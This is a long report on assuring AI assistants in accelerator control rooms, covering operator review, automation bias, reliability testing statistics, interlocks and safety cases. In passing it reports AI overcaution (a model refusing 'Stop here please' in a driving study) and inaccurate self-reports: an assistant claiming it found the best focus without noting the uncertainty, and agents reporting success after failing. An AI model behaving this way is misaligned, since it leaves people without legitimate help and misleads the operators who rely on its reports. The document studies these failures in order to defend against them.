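Some evidence from control rooms supports giving operators advice. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new nuclear operators. After training and a qualification test, they used a support system that identifies the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system improved their performance and reduced their mental burden. This result doesn't establish how often the students would have caught a wrong recommendation, which an experiment can measure only if some of the advice is wrong.

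The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger, randomised trial that did include wrong advice. In it, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Neither this trial nor the nuclear experiment involved accelerator operators, but the finding about effort probably applies to them, since an operator who rejects a script at the ALS may need several hours to write one by hand.

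Other evidence suggests that professionals do not have a strong automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, though these counts are approximate because its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found the bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work.

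Trained staff can also trust automation too much, even when lives are at stake. In 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts that the crews had the final decision to fire but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of trusting the system without question.

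Experience may make operators less likely to defer to a model. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites a 2005 experiment in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when a support system disagreed. This counts against plans to staff control rooms with less specialised operators. The paper also finds mixed evidence on time pressure, whose effects may depend on the task.

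### What review does to 200 proposals

Suppose an assistant makes N proposals a week, a share p of them are wrong, and operators catch a share c of the wrong ones. Then

wrong actions per week = N × p × (1 − c)

If the assistant makes 200 proposals a week and 5% are wrong, reviewers have 10 errors to catch. If they catch 80%, two wrong actions reach the machine each week, and if they catch 50%, five do. To judge whether that is acceptable, a laboratory also needs to know how often people make mistakes without the assistant. If operators doing the same 200 jobs by hand got 3% wrong, there would be six wrong actions a week, one more than with the assistant and the weaker review.

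A more accurate model can lead operators to review its proposals less carefully. If only 1% of the proposals are wrong, operators see two wrong ones a week and may stop looking closely. If they stop checking altogether, two wrong actions get through each week, as many as with the worse model and careful review.

Boredom is only part of the reason. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of spotting rare events, shows that the catch rate can fall even when the operator stays alert. Imagine that each proposal gives the operator some level of suspicion. For good proposals it averages 0, for wrong ones it averages d, and in both cases it varies with a standard deviation of 1. The operator refuses whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold t. The threshold that minimises the total cost is

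t = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of refusing a good proposal / cost of approving a wrong one) ]

The first term is the midpoint between good and wrong proposals. The second raises the threshold when errors are rare or refusals are expensive. The table gives some calculated examples:

| Share wrong | Cost of a wrong approval, relative to a needless refusal | d | Wrong proposals caught | Good proposals refused |
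|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 1 | 2 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 2 | 5% | about 0.01% |
| 5% | 20 | 2 | 85% | 16% |
| 5% | 20 | 1 | 71% | 33% |

In the first three rows, the operator is equally good at telling wrong proposals from right ones, but the catch rate falls from 84% to 5% as errors become rarer. In the fourth row, an operator who treats a wrong approval as 20 times worse than a needless refusal keeps the catch rate high but refuses about 31 good proposals each week. In the last row, good wording makes wrong proposals harder to recognize, so the operator catches fewer errors and refuses twice as many good proposals.

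Real operators do not calculate thresholds, so the exact percentages don't matter much. But a laboratory that complains every time an operator refuses encourages its operators to behave like those in the second row.

Operator review also catches some of the same errors as the coded limits. Suppose operators working alone would catch eight of the ten wrong proposals, including four with absurd values. If the tool layer blocks those four, the operators see the other six and catch four of them, so two still get through. Applying the 80% catch rate to those six would give an estimate of 1.2 missed proposals, which is too low because the limits have already removed the easy cases.

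A laboratory can measure its catch rate by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue and setting the tool layer to block them if somebody approves them. Airport security similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Reviewers also see errors more often this way, which should help keep them alert.

### What a reviewer needs

The operator needs enough time to check each proposal. Checking 200 proposals a week takes ten hours at three minutes each. Spending 20 seconds on each would cut the total to just over an hour, but nobody can compare a PV with an independent reading that quickly. If the laboratory can't spare the ten hours, it should ask for fewer approvals and restrict what the agent can do without approval.

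The operator's evidence has to come from a source other than the model. CISA and its partner agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration sensors, temperature sensors and their own senses. At an accelerator, the equivalent might be a beam position monitor that the agent did not choose.

Operators also need to understand what will happen if they approve a change. An approval screen could take the device's description from the signal database instead of the model, and show the present value, the proposed value and the beamlines that the change could affect. It should also show whether restoring the old setting would undo any harm.

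An operator must be able to refuse a proposed action without extra work or penalty. Refusing must take no more clicks than approving, and the software must do nothing if nobody answers. The operator also needs another way to get the job done, such as an existing routine, and a supervisor who doesn't count refusals as delays.

Staff who rely on AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails, according to CISA and its partners. A laboratory could schedule some shifts without the assistant to maintain these skills, which would also let it compare error rates with and without the assistant.

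Even a careful operator cannot stop a fault that develops faster than a person can react. Where AI directly influences control, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state to trigger human intervention. During a long scan, for example, software could pause the script whenever the beam lifetime drops, so that the operator can use the new information to decide whether to continue.

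### Approving a plan, a step or a write

Hellert and colleagues' framework can require approval at every step or only for sensitive operations. Their insertion-device scan shows the difference. It measured how the beam size changed with the magnet gaps, and it had six stages, from interpreting the dates to drawing the plots.

| What the operator approves | Requests in the scan | What the operator can check | What is easy to miss |
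|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | 1 | The aim, the order of steps, and whether hardware will move | The actual PVs and gap values, which later steps supply |
| Every step | 6 | PVs, values and code as they appear | The one request that matters among five harmless ones |
| Writes only | 1 | The script that moves the devices | Earlier mistakes, which now appear as ordinary names and numbers |
| Every setting | About 60 per device | One movement at a time | Almost anything, after the first few dozen |

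The operator has the best chance of catching a misunderstood request when approving the plan. If the user said to leave one device alone and the plan does not list it as an exception, the operator can see the mistake before anything happens. But the operator cannot approve the movements at that stage, because the software has not yet looked up the PVs or the gap ranges.

The operator should probably approve a task like this twice, once for the plan and once just before the first write. The second request should list every device with its lowest and highest setting. Steps that only read can run without approval, since asking about harmless steps mostly trains people to click "yes".

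An approval should cover one exact plan. When Wall and colleagues repeated the same prompt, the model suggested different and often more creative sequences of actions. Having approved a request once is therefore little reason to approve it again. If the software retries a write or makes a new plan after a failure, it should ask for approval again. The ALS framework can also ask for approval before an agent saves a note for later sessions.

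### Explanations as evidence

Many assistants explain their proposals, which can help a reviewer who knows the subject, but the explanation is still output from the same model. At the microscope, the assistant changed the focus in steps of 20 nanometres until the image score fell, went back one step, and announced that it had found the best focus. Its two images at that setting scored 1,811.02 and 1,805.81, a difference of 0.3%, so a drop of that size could be noise. The announcement did not convey this uncertainty. A plot of score against focus would have let the user judge whether the assistant had found the best setting.

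Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for the nuclear industry in *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*. At Idaho National Laboratory, they asked an assistant based on GPT-4o three questions, each worded three ways, and compared the answers.

In one question, the researchers asked the assistant for the stiffness (Young's modulus) of Inconel 690, a nickel alloy used in reactors. It gave 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three values are reasonable at room temperature, but the stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at about 1,090 °C, and none of the answers mentioned temperature. When the researchers asked which factor mattered most, the assistant correctly named temperature. A reviewer can ask the same follow-up question, although it works best for someone who already suspects that something is missing.

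Another question was about how stress affects the time operators take to perform control-room actions. In all three answers, stress slowed operators down. None mentioned that some kinds of acute stress make people act faster but make more errors. An operator comparing the answers would not have noticed this omission, because all three agreed. The researchers also asked all three versions of the question in one conversation, so the earlier answers may have influenced the later ones. Asking each version in a separate conversation would be a fairer test.

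Lybeck and colleagues scored the agreement with cosine similarity, which treats each answer as a list of word counts, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

They warn that scoring answers by the words they share ignores meaning. "Valve is open" and "valve is not open" share three words, so their cosine similarity is 3 / (√3 × √4), or 87%. That is as high as the scores for three equally correct answers about the screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. A control room should not use such a score to decide whether two diagnoses agree.

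Reviewers also need to check references, and a citation helps them only if it links to the document. When asked for five publications on microreactors, the assistant listed one book with the wrong editor and another that does not seem to exist.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this is becoming a less dependable record of the true basis of a proposal for a reviewer to check. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. CISA and its partners call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial plants.

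Visible reasoning can still give an operator a reason to refuse, for example if it mentions the wrong magnet. Reasoning that looks sound is a much weaker reason to approve. To approve an action, the operator needs the tool layer's record of which signals the agent read and what values came back, along with a reading from an instrument outside the agent's control.

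## How much testing a reliability claim needs

If a laboratory tests an assistant 200 times and sees no failures, it can be fairly sure that the failure rate is below 2%. It can't be sure that the rate is below 1%, because an assistant with a 1% failure rate would still have a 13% chance of passing all 200 tests. Whether a 2% limit is good enough depends on the barriers between a wrong answer and the machine.

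### The bands in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 gives numerical failure limits for each safety integrity level. The limit is an average probability of failing when needed if the safety function has to act at most once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour if it has to act more often or continuously. The once-a-year dividing line comes from *Control systems*, guidance by Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

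| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand figures and risk reduction factors are in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from a cross-industry group. The hourly figures are in the European Spallation Source's *IEC61508 Overall Safety Requirements and their Allocation Document for PSS0* (2018), a draft analysis for personnel protection at this accelerator-driven neutron source in Sweden.

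The bands apply to whole safety functions. Software within a function inherits part of its requirement, as Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) point out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. But the standard only recommends methods for developing the software and does not require anyone to demonstrate that it meets its part of the requirement. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases where anyone had done so.

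### Counting tests without a failure

If a system fails each test with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a tester chooses n so that a system exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at 200 tests a week |
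|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 | 1 day |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 1.5 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 15 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | almost 3 years |

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per test is below p takes about n = 3/p tests without a failure. The same rule applies to operating hours, so showing that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. That rate meets only the least strict limit of SIL 1.

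One failure raises the requirement for 1 in 100 from 299 tests to 473. The tester now needs

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

and has to settle on this plan beforehand. If the tester plans 299 tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 473, a system at the limit gets through 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) avoids this problem with a confidence interval that remains valid whenever the tester stops.

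A good system can also fail a short test. A system that fails one test in 200 on average, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of passing all 299. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) addresses this case by controlling both the chance of accepting a bad system and the chance of rejecting a good one. To have an 80% chance of accepting this system, a tester needs roughly 1,950 tests and can allow up to 12 failures.

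### No failures in 200 trials

In the APEXA motor test, Tripathi and colleagues ran 50 scenarios on four models, and the coded checks let through no unsafe commands. Solving the formula for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 independent trials, the limit is 1.5%. But if the four models always behave alike on a given scenario, there are really only 50 trials, and the limit is 5.8%. A standard correction covers the cases in between. With m results per scenario and a correlation of ρ between them,

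effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 200 trials are worth 80, and the limit is 3.7%.

Reading the code and testing chosen cases is a better way to justify the coded checks than any of these figures. The checks are deterministic, so repeating a scenario on another model adds little, and random tests are a poor way to find the faults that such code tends to have. For example, a check might accept any position when the motor's controller returns a blank instead of a limit. Thousands of ordinary requests might never trigger this fault, but an engineer who reads the code could spot it in minutes. The engineer can then test blanks, wrong units, and positions just below, at and just above the limit.

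Statistics are useful for estimating how often a model sends a command that the checks have to block, since this varies. They can also help with a check that is too complicated to analyse fully. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* describes a method that calculates exact failure probabilities for the program paths where this is practical and estimates the rest by sampling.

### What the formula assumes

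The formula is valid only if the tests represent real use, the trials are independent, the system stays the same and the tester notices every failure. All four assumptions are hard to meet with a language model.

Representing real use requires an operational profile, which lists the kinds of request a system will receive and how often each occurs. In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, the failure probability is a weighted sum over all requests x:

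P(failure) = Σ P(x) · failure(x)

Suppose an assistant fails on 0.2% of routine requests and 10% of requests about faults. If 5% of requests are about faults, it fails 0.7% of the time overall. During a difficult restart, when half the requests are about faults, it fails 5.1% of the time. A laboratory that drew its tests from a quiet month, with almost no faults, would measure a failure rate close to 0.2%.

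*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 90.9% of one set of reading questions correctly but only 55.2% of another. If a tenth of its work resembled the harder set and the rest resembled the easier one, it would get about 87% right. If nine tenths resembled the harder set, it would get about 59% right. The low score is a bit odd, since the smaller GPT-4o mini got 82% on the same set, but the weighting works the same way whatever the score.

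Tests designed to find faults serve a different purpose from tests that estimate reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Over 50 years, removing 100 such faults prevents one failure, while removing a single fault that appears every five years prevents ten. A tester can still include more rare situations than occur in practice, as long as the analysis reweights the results to match the operational profile.

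Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as the tested ones, because a single unusual input can be enough to cause a failure. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that is triggered by a certain combination of inputs. Years of good records from users who never sent that combination don't show that the software is reliable for a customer whose plant occasionally sends it. With a language model, almost every conversation is new, so a laboratory can't show that future inputs will have the same distribution. It can only argue that they will be similar enough, and it needs separate evidence for that. For the same reason, "two years without an incident" at another facility is weak support for a reliability claim.

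Test questions are not independent when they share a cause or a history. Thirty questions about the same vacuum trip provide much less evidence than thirty independent trials. Ladkin and Littlewood also require software to start each run from a known state. An agent that carries notes from one session to the next does not meet this requirement unless the tester resets the notes or treats the whole history as part of the input. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say their method suits single tasks in fresh sessions and that agents with memory or tools need a different approach.

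A change to the system can invalidate the test count even if the model's weights stay the same. Zhao includes the system prompt, sampling settings, retrieval, filters and routing in the tested configuration. At 200 tests a week, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 15 weeks, and a vendor could easily replace the model version in that time. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 warns that a model under continuous improvement moves away from the behaviour that engineers verified.

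Missed failures make the result look better than it is. If reviewers or a judging model notice only a share s of failures, then

true limit = apparent limit / s

With s = 60%, a run of 299 apparent successes supports a limit of 1.7%, and the tester needs 498 to support 1%. This correction assumes that failures on difficult questions are no easier to miss than failures on simple ones, which is probably optimistic. Zhao cites a study in which people overlooked some wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. False alarms also matter, because a judge that wrongly fails 1% of good answers will report about three failures in 299 tests of a perfect system.

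### A ten-step task

A step that almost always works can still make a long task unreliable. If each of ten steps fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is

P(task fails) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

| Failure rate per step | Failure rate per ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 1% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% |

Steps in an agent's task are rarely independent. If each step of a ten-step task fails 1% of the time, between 1% and 10% of tasks will fail. The figure is 1% if the failures always occur together and 10% if no two ever occur in the same task. This range assumes that the 1% includes failures caused by bad input from earlier steps. A test that gives each step perfect input will miss those failures, and the task may then fail more than 10% of the time.

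Testing whole tasks is therefore better. To show that a ten-step task fails less than 1% of the time, a laboratory needs 299 complete runs without a failure, or 2,990 steps. Showing that each of ten different kinds of step fails less than 0.1% of the time would take 2,995 tests of each kind, about 30,000 in total, and would still miss faults in the handover between steps.

A check between steps helps more than a small improvement in the model. If software catches 90% of the errors at each step and the agent then corrects them, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and a ten-step task fails 1% of the time instead of 9.6%.

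### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic case against relying on tests for the most critical software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure must be about 10 billion hours, so a tester would have to run one copy for 1.14 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure.

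Reaching the required reliability by finding and fixing bugs would take too long. Butler and Finelli used data from a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. They extrapolated that the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. Increasing total testing time 12-fold improved the mean time to failure less than 4-fold. They also pointed out that a fix can introduce a fault worse than the old one, so evidence from before the fix no longer fully applies. This is a particular concern with language models because corrections to them are hard to isolate.

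A good record with a development method is not enough either. If a method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, and an assessor starts with no opinion about it, the probability of success on the next one is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successes in a row give 92%, which is far from the certainty that a critical system needs.

Testing is still useful for language models. A laboratory can test an assistant against a limit of 1 in 100 in less than two weeks. But testing cannot be the sole support for a model that replaces an interlock. Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit, although others often cite them for 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers have made very large simulated tests practical, but the doubt is then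 whether the test equipment and the method of judging correctness are right. For an assistant that explains faults, judging correctness is likely to be the weak point, since experts may disagree about the cause.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more favourable, arguing that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. The two positions are compatible, and Ashmore's gives laboratories a reason not to skip a feasible measurement just because a much harder one is impossible.

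### Bringing in earlier evidence

Bayesian methods combine test results with what an assessor already had reason to believe. Littlewood and Strigini first worked out what happens with essentially no prior knowledge. After a system has run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another failure-free period of the same length is therefore only 50%. For separate tests, if all failure rates are equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m requests all succeed after n successes and no failures is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After 299 successes, an assistant has a 60% chance of handling the next 200 requests without a failure. That figure is more useful to a control room than a failure rate "below 1% with 95% confidence".

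Prior evidence can reduce the number of new tests. If an assessor gives earlier results the weight of 200 failure-free tests, the laboratory needs only 99 more to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. That weight is difficult to justify, because results from last year's model, or from another accelerator with different signal names, may deserve much less. For very strict limits, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor with 1,000 hours of testing can claim a median time to failure of a million hours only by believing roughly that figure from the start.

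The reply is more convincing for small programs that might contain no faults at all. Suppose that inspection and proof justify 90% confidence that a range check is perfect. In the worst case for the assessor, an imperfect check fails at the rate to be ruled out. To bring the probability of that case below 5%, the laboratory needs 75 failure-free tests instead of 299 for a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 7,472 instead of 29,956 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. Nobody could justify 90% confidence that a general-purpose language model is perfect, so this method supports the tool layer much better than the model.

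Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have adapted Bayesian methods to language models. An assessor gives a range of priors, which is more honest than choosing a single convenient one. For example, the assessor might put reliability between 80% and 90%, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 observations would justify. The method returns a range of results and can predict the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. However, the study used coding and reading benchmarks, and used dataset sizes in place of the frequency of real requests, so it does not test whether the predictions hold in service.

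Zhao, who also worked on that method, proposes that a claim should name the users, the task, the severity of failure and the model version. In his example, a company accepts a customer-support assistant only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% per billing conversation. That would take 119 independent conversations without a serious failure. He presents the approach as a research plan, and nobody has yet validated it end to end.

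In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), four language models translated requirements into a formal language for describing engineering systems. All 604 cases eventually passed the conformance checks, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5% for that mixture of models and prompts, but if each model had a quarter of the cases, the limit for any one model would be 2%. Passing the checks also doesn't show that a description matches what the engineer wanted.

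An operator needs to know more than how often a system fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses measures from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including repeatable behaviour, predictable failures and limits on harm. Two agents that each fail once in 100 tasks can pose very different risks if one stops and asks for help when it fails while the other reports success.

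### What an independent interlock changes

An interlock can reduce the reliability that the model needs to a level that testing can reach. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 commands a year, any unsafe command that gets through causes damage, and the laboratory accepts damage once in 1,000 years. With independent barriers,

damage per year = commands per year × P(unsafe command) × P(every barrier fails)

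| Barriers | Unsafe commands allowed from the model | Failure-free tests at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |
| Interlock that fails once in 1,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| The same interlock, and a tool layer that misses 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| The same interlock, and a tool layer that misses 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 299 |

The table allows for two different tool layers because an ordinary control program can be credited with only limited reliability. ESS assumes that a protective loop in the normal control system fails at least once in 10 demands, however well it seems to work. To justify a claim of 1 failure in 100 demands, a laboratory would have to develop the tool layer as rigorously as a safety function.

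ESS also credits an alarm that needs a response from the control room with a failure probability no better than 1 in 10. The credit applies only if the operator has at least ten minutes to respond, regular practice and a written procedure, and if an error by a control-room operator did not start the event. If the operator approved the bad command, a laboratory should not count the same operator's response to the alarm as an independent barrier.

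In every row with an interlock, the interlock has to act about once a year, which is the limit for low-demand operation. If the model makes errors ten times as often as assumed, the interlock will have to act about ten times a year. Engineers then have to assess it by its failure rate per hour, and the original calculation may no longer apply. The laboratory should therefore monitor how often the agent triggers the interlock, because a rising count is evidence, available before any damage occurs, that the error rate is higher than assumed.

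### When barriers fail together

The multiplication in the table is valid only if the barriers fail independently. The 61508 Association works through an example with two shut-off valves, either of which can stop the flow. By its formula, a single valve fails on about 1 demand in 105. If the valves' failures had no common cause, both would fail on about 1 demand in 8,200. If 10% of failures have a cause that affects both valves, both fail on about 1 demand in 950. Common causes then account for roughly 90% of the remaining risk, so buying better valves would help less than separating them.

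Engineers have decades of data for estimating that 10% for valves. No such record exists for language models, so a laboratory has to look for shared causes of failure itself. For example, an agent may read a beam position monitor with a false offset and steer the beam towards the wall. If the interlock relies on the same monitor, it will register a well-centred beam and do nothing. A separate beam loss monitor would still detect the problem.

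Barriers that look unrelated on a wiring diagram can fail together if they rely on the same document. Suppose the agent chooses an unsafe current once in 100 commands, the tool layer misses 1 in 100 of these, and the operator misses 1 in 10 of the rest. If these failures are independent, one command in 100,000 is unsafe and gets through. Now suppose the agent, the operator and the engineer who set the tool layer's range all used the same manual, and one command in 1,000 relies on a maximum current that the manual lists too high. Unsafe commands then get through about 100 times as often.

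A second language model is a weak barrier even if another company trained it. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail together even if their programmers worked separately. Suppose two models each fail on 0.1% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones, and one request in ten is hard. Each model fails on about 1.1% of requests overall. Multiplying the two averages gives one joint failure in 8,400 requests, but the models would actually fail together about once in 1,000.

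Waiting for joint failures is a slow way to measure how often they occur. In an example from Butler and Finelli, a tester could run three versions of a program for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and still underestimate their combined failure rate by a factor of more than 300. A laboratory can learn more by deliberately creating the common cause. On a test system, engineers can put a wrong limit in the manual or an offset on a shared sensor, send a command that depends on the faulty value, and record which barriers still stop the command.

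## Building the assurance case and releasing in stages

After a laboratory has measured its assistant's errors, tested the limits and worked out which barriers fail together, it still has to decide whether to switch the assistant on. It can base that decision on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The case sets out the test results, the design and the remaining doubts so that other people can challenge the reasoning.

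### The parts of a case

Suppose the claim is that an agent cannot set a corrector magnet outside −5 to +5 A. The context is the agent, the magnets and the version of the tool layer that the claim covers. The evidence is a code review and tests at the limits. The argument is that this evidence is enough because every write passes through the tool layer, which rejects values outside the range. People tend to leave the argument out because it seems obvious. When it is written down, a reviewer can see that nobody tested whether every write passes through the tool layer.

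Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected wind shear higher up. From 46 papers, they derived 16 criteria for recording a defeater, including who raised it, which version of the system it concerns, what risk remains after the fix, and what should prompt another review. They have applied the cards to two case studies but have not yet run a user study, so it is not yet known whether the cards improve decisions.

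Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases, the best-known kind of assurance case, in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this as part of a move from fixed rules to goals, with the operator responsible for showing how it meets them. This approach suits control-room assistants because hardly any fixed rules exist for them.

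### Methods for learned components

The best-known method for assuring machine learning comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: defining the component's safety role, writing its requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, engineers produce evidence, 34 pieces in all, and fit it into a ready-made argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole process to a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking.

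The first two stages carry over well to language models. Hawkins and colleagues turn "identify pedestrians" into a testable requirement that the box drawn around a pedestrian be at most 10% too large in any dimension. Similarly, "find the RF fault" could become "name the failed subsystem or decline to answer, within 60 seconds". AMLAS also lets engineers set less strict requirements for the learned component if conventional parts or human oversight share the work.

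AMLAS focuses on models that a team trains on labelled examples and then freezes. A laboratory that uses somebody else's language model did not choose the data or run the training, so it has little evidence for the data and training stages. Fine-tuning the model supplies some evidence, but only about the added examples.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and error, such as the network that outperformed the language models at tuning DESY's simulated beamline. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues add a separate argument that relies on capability tests, independent audits and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. This argument and the AMLAS argument are both part of a wider argument about the whole system. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) builds on this framework for closed-source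 models in safety-critical settings.

The wider argument is essential because a model that is safe in general may not be safe in a particular use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the first upstream safety and the second downstream safety. A vendor's upstream tests may check whether the model will explain how to make a bomb, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it can tell a failed klystron from a faulty meter.

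The most concrete attempt at an assurance case so far is discouraging. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) drew up a safety argument for Talk2Drive, an open-source program that uses a language model to turn a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. They tested it with four models, speaking 30 commands to each. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the request "Stop here please". Three of the models averaged 1.8 to 3.7 seconds from speech to command, but the slowest response with Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds. They marked several goals in their argument incomplete, including one for a safety monitor, because it was unclear how the monitor would work.

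They also report that the models chose the same command as a keyword rule 57% to 70% of the time. This is poor evidence either way, since the rule turns "Please speed up" into a lane change to the left. More usefully, they report that when the speech recogniser returned empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", the system still issued a lane change to the left. Ordinary software should have blocked a command issued without a request, and replacing the dated models would not add that check.

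### Cases that confirm what their authors want

People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, and they can easily collect only the evidence in favour. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a case can degenerate into a bureaucratic exercise. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this risk. Industries adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, and Habli and colleagues also concede that there is no robust evidence that they work as a form of regulation.

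Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection, arguing that safety cases for advanced AI harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. In their view, the criticism applies to cases written just before release to justify a finished product. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

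The reply is right about what a case should be, but it doesn't explain how to prevent bad ones. A laboratory can make bad cases less likely by having someone outside the project look for defeaters and by agreeing on the pass marks before anyone sees the results. It can also ask whether the case has ever changed a decision. If two years of work on it have never delayed a release or removed a function, it is probably just paperwork. Long cases are more prone to this because few people read them carefully to the end. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) mentions documents of several hundred pages and proposes using language models to help review them. A model may well find gaps, but a person has to judge each one, and the model under assessment should not be the reviewer.

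### A worked case: RF faults

Take an invented light source whose assistant diagnoses RF faults and may propose changes to 12 RF and magnet setpoints. The top claim is:

*Version 1.0 of the assistant is acceptably safe for diagnosing RF faults in the storage ring and proposing changes to 12 listed setpoints, each of which an operator must approve.*

"Acceptably safe" needs a definition that can turn out false. Here it means that the assistant creates no risk to people or equipment beyond what the safety analysis allows, and that it causes at most two beam losses a year on average. Five sub-claims support the top claim:

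| Sub-claim | Rests on | Evidence needed | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only approved values within limits reach the 12 channels | Tool layer and EPICS gateway | Code review, tests at the limits, attempts to write by other routes | A script on the same computer has its own connection |
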